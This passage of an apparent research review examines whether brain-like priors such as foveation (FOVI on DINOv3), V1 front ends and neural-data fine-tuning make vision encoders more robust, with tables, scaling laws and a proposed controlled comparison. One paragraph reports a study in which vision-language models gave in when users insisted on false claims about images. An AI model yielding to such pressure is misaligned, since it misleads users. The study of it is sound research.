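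Researchers have also fine-tuned pretrained networks on brain data to better predict brain responses. *Contrastive Learning to Fine-Tune Feature Extraction Models for the Visual Cortex* (2024) adapts a separate copy of AlexNet to the fMRI responses of each visual region. The tuned copies beat the original in eight of nine people, and the average correlation with the recorded responses rose by 7%. The paper measures neural prediction, not whether the tuned networks handle noise or attacks any better.

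Two studies from 2026 tested the reverse, whether robust models match the brain better. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* keeps an fMRI decoder fixed and changes only the features it has to recover from brain activity. Features from adversarially robust versions of CLIP consistently gave better results than those from standard CLIP. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* compares ResNet-50s trained with labels, DINO's method, captions, and adversarial training. The adversarially trained model came closest to recovering the patterns that one person's brain activity predicts in another's. Neither study shows that training on brain data would make CLIP robust.

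In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared 12 vision-language models and found that those that better predicted fMRI responses in V1–V3 gave in less often when a user insisted on something false about an image (r = −0.441). The study tested resistance to misleading text rather than robustness to altered images.

### A foveated DINOv3

Foveation is the only biological prior that has been compared directly with ordinary input on a current encoder. Blauch and colleagues built FOVI, which gives a pretrained DINOv3 transformer an eye-like input, sharpest at the center, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on ordinary low-resolution images.

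FOVI places its samples on rings around the fixation point, with the same logarithmic spacing as the log-polar map. A log-polar map has equally many samples on every ring, which crowds them together near the centre. FOVI instead varies the number so that neighbouring samples are about equally far apart along a ring and between rings:

$$n(r)=\frac{2\pi r}{(r+a)\,\Delta}$$

Here n is the number of samples on a ring of radius r, and Δ is the step between rings on the logarithmic scale. The constant a controls the strength of foveation, and a very large value gives uniform sampling. With Δ = 0.1, a ring at r = a has about 31 samples, and the number approaches 63 far into the periphery.

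DINOv3 normally cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and turns each into a token. FOVI groups neighbouring samples into 64 patches, which are small at the centre and larger away from it, and resamples the pretrained patch filter to fit each patch.

The network then needs some retraining. Blauch and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each pretrained weight matrix W and learns only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

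$$\hat W=W+BA$$

For a 384 × 384 matrix, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 147,456.

They adapted two sizes of DINOv3, the small S+ and the much larger H+. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

| Encoder and input | Fixations | Pixels | Billions of operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H+, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 172.4 | 87.1 |
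| H+, FOVI | 1 | 3,976 | 58.4 | 84.4 |
| H+, FOVI | 3 | 11,928 | 175.3 | 85.3 |
| S+, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 6.2 | 79.4 |
| S+, FOVI | 1 | 3,976 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| S+, uniform low resolution | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 69.3 |
| S+, log-polar | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
| S+, FOVI | 3 | 11,928 | 6.1 | 73.5 |
| S+, uniform low resolution | 3 | 12,288 | 6.1 | 72.6 |

With one fixation, the FOVI H+ model keeps 97% of its full-resolution accuracy using about a third of the computation. This reduction is useful, but nearly all of it comes from processing fewer pixels and patches. Uniform low-resolution images reduce computation just as much, and S+ is only 0.7 points less accurate with them than with FOVI. Blauch and colleagues don't report that control for H+. With three fixations, FOVI uses about as much computation as the full-resolution model and is still less accurate.

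The case for foveation may be stronger with large images. The FOVI paper calculates that 20 fixations at FOVI's resolution take about a hundredth as many operations as one pass over a 1,024 × 1,024 image.

FOVI therefore improves efficiency and slightly improves accuracy at a fixed pixel budget. Its effect on robustness is unknown, because Blauch and colleagues didn't test it on corrupted or attacked images. Their version of S+ with FOVI's patch method but almost uniform sampling would be an excellent control for such a test. It scored 69.3% on clean images with one fixation, the same as the ordinary low-resolution model.

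### Larger models don't keep getting closer to neurons

If resemblance to the brain made large encoders robust, their neural predictivity should improve along with their robustness. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested the first part of this by training more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. They varied the architecture, the size and the number of training images, from one per category to full datasets. They then scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. Their fitted curves are

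$$S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where C is the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45, while the behavioural score rises from 0.39 to 0.54. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

Their experiment also somewhat supports the idea that priors replace missing experience. With few training images, ResNets and the recurrent CORnet-S matched neurons better than vision transformers did, but the scores converged as the training sets grew. However, the experiment tested convolution and recurrence rather than V1 filters, and it measured neural match rather than robustness.

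*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 existing networks with recordings from 95 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. Extra internet data, self-supervision and adversarial training didn't improve these predictions, but training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people had found informative did.

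The decline is less certain than the levelling-off because each monkey saw only 14 photographs, the neurons came from face-selective areas, and the networks had very different training recipes. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that a short period of adversarial fine-tuning improved alignment, in contrast to Linsley and colleagues. But both studies suggest that scale alone eventually stops bringing networks closer to neurons. Neither study measured corruption robustness or included DINOv3. If encoders keep improving on corrupted images while their neural scores stay flat, a closer neural match is unlikely to explain the improvement.

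### Why retrofitting is hard

A designer can't simply replace the first layer of a pretrained encoder with a VOneBlock, because the later layers have learned to use the features that the original layer produces. In FOVI, a foveated DINOv3 with its pretrained layers frozen was about 30 points less accurate on 100 ImageNet categories than the version with LoRA in the patch filter and the first half of the network. FOVI reuses the original patch filter, and a bank of Gabor filters would produce features that differ more from those the later layers were trained on.

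Retraining the whole encoder can hurt performance too. Full fine-tuning of the foveated DINOv3 was about 10 points worse than LoRA because the network overfitted. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* also reports better results with LoRA, with the large encoder averaging 0.774, compared with 0.681 under full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method can therefore affect performance more than any front end is likely to.

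A front end that outputs an ordinary image can be added without changing the pretrained encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses such a front end, though it is not biologically inspired. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which roughly preserves local brightness. The paper applies it to DINOv2 and to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen SigLIP encoder. Adversarial training of that encoder would mean retraining the entire model, so an input stage that needs little compute is attractive.

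R-Blur or a retinal filter could also go in front of a pretrained encoder. But freezing the encoder would lose much of the benefit, because a large part of VOneNets' protection comes from later layers that learned to cope with noise. The rounding step in dithering has no useful gradient, so tests of dithering need an attack that doesn't rely on that gradient.

Neural-data fine-tuning leaves the first layer alone but has far less data than pretraining. In one of the largest macaque datasets, Papale and co-workers recorded from V1, V4 and IT in two animals, using 1,046 electrodes in one and 960 in the other, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports 22,248 training images, each shown once. Only the 100 test images have 30 repetitions, which can be averaged to reduce noise. CLIP's original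 training set had 400 million captioned images, about 18,000 times as many as the macaque training set.

With so little data, a large encoder can memorise the recordings, as even AlexNet did in the 2024 fMRI study when its features were tuned by regression. Researchers can generate more training targets with a model that predicts neural responses to new images, as they did for mouse and macaque V1. But if that model uses features from a pretrained encoder, the targets may mostly repeat information the encoder already contains.

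### A fair comparison

A convincing test would start several versions from the same checkpoint, for instance DINOv3 S+, and change one thing in each.

| Version | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first stage, fine-tuned | The extra training alone helps |
| Biological first stage or real neural target | The biological prior helps |
| Simple stage with matched blur and noise, or a shuffled or pixel-based target | Coarse detail, noise or any added constraint is enough |
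| Ordinary first stage, adversarially fine-tuned | The same compute works better when spent on attacks |

Every version should get the same images, augmentation, fine-tuning method and total compute, including the compute used by the front end and by any model that generates neural targets. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each version and choose among them using corruptions that don't appear in the final test. They should run the comparison with and without strong augmentation.

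The final evaluation should report results for each type of corruption separately and include natural distribution shifts. Attacks should use perturbation sizes of both 1/255 and 4/255, pass gradients through the front end, and average those gradients over any noise or random fixations. Models trained on neural data should also be tested on categories absent from the recordings, because alignment with IT did not improve robustness on unfamiliar categories.

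Repeating the comparison on encoders with different amounts of pretraining would directly test whether the prior compensates for missing experience. If so, its gain on corruptions should shrink as the pretraining set grows, while its gain under adversarial attack should not. Gokce and Schrimpf have published their trained networks, including versions of the same architectures trained on datasets ranging from one image per category to all of ImageNet, so a small version of this test could begin without new pretraining.
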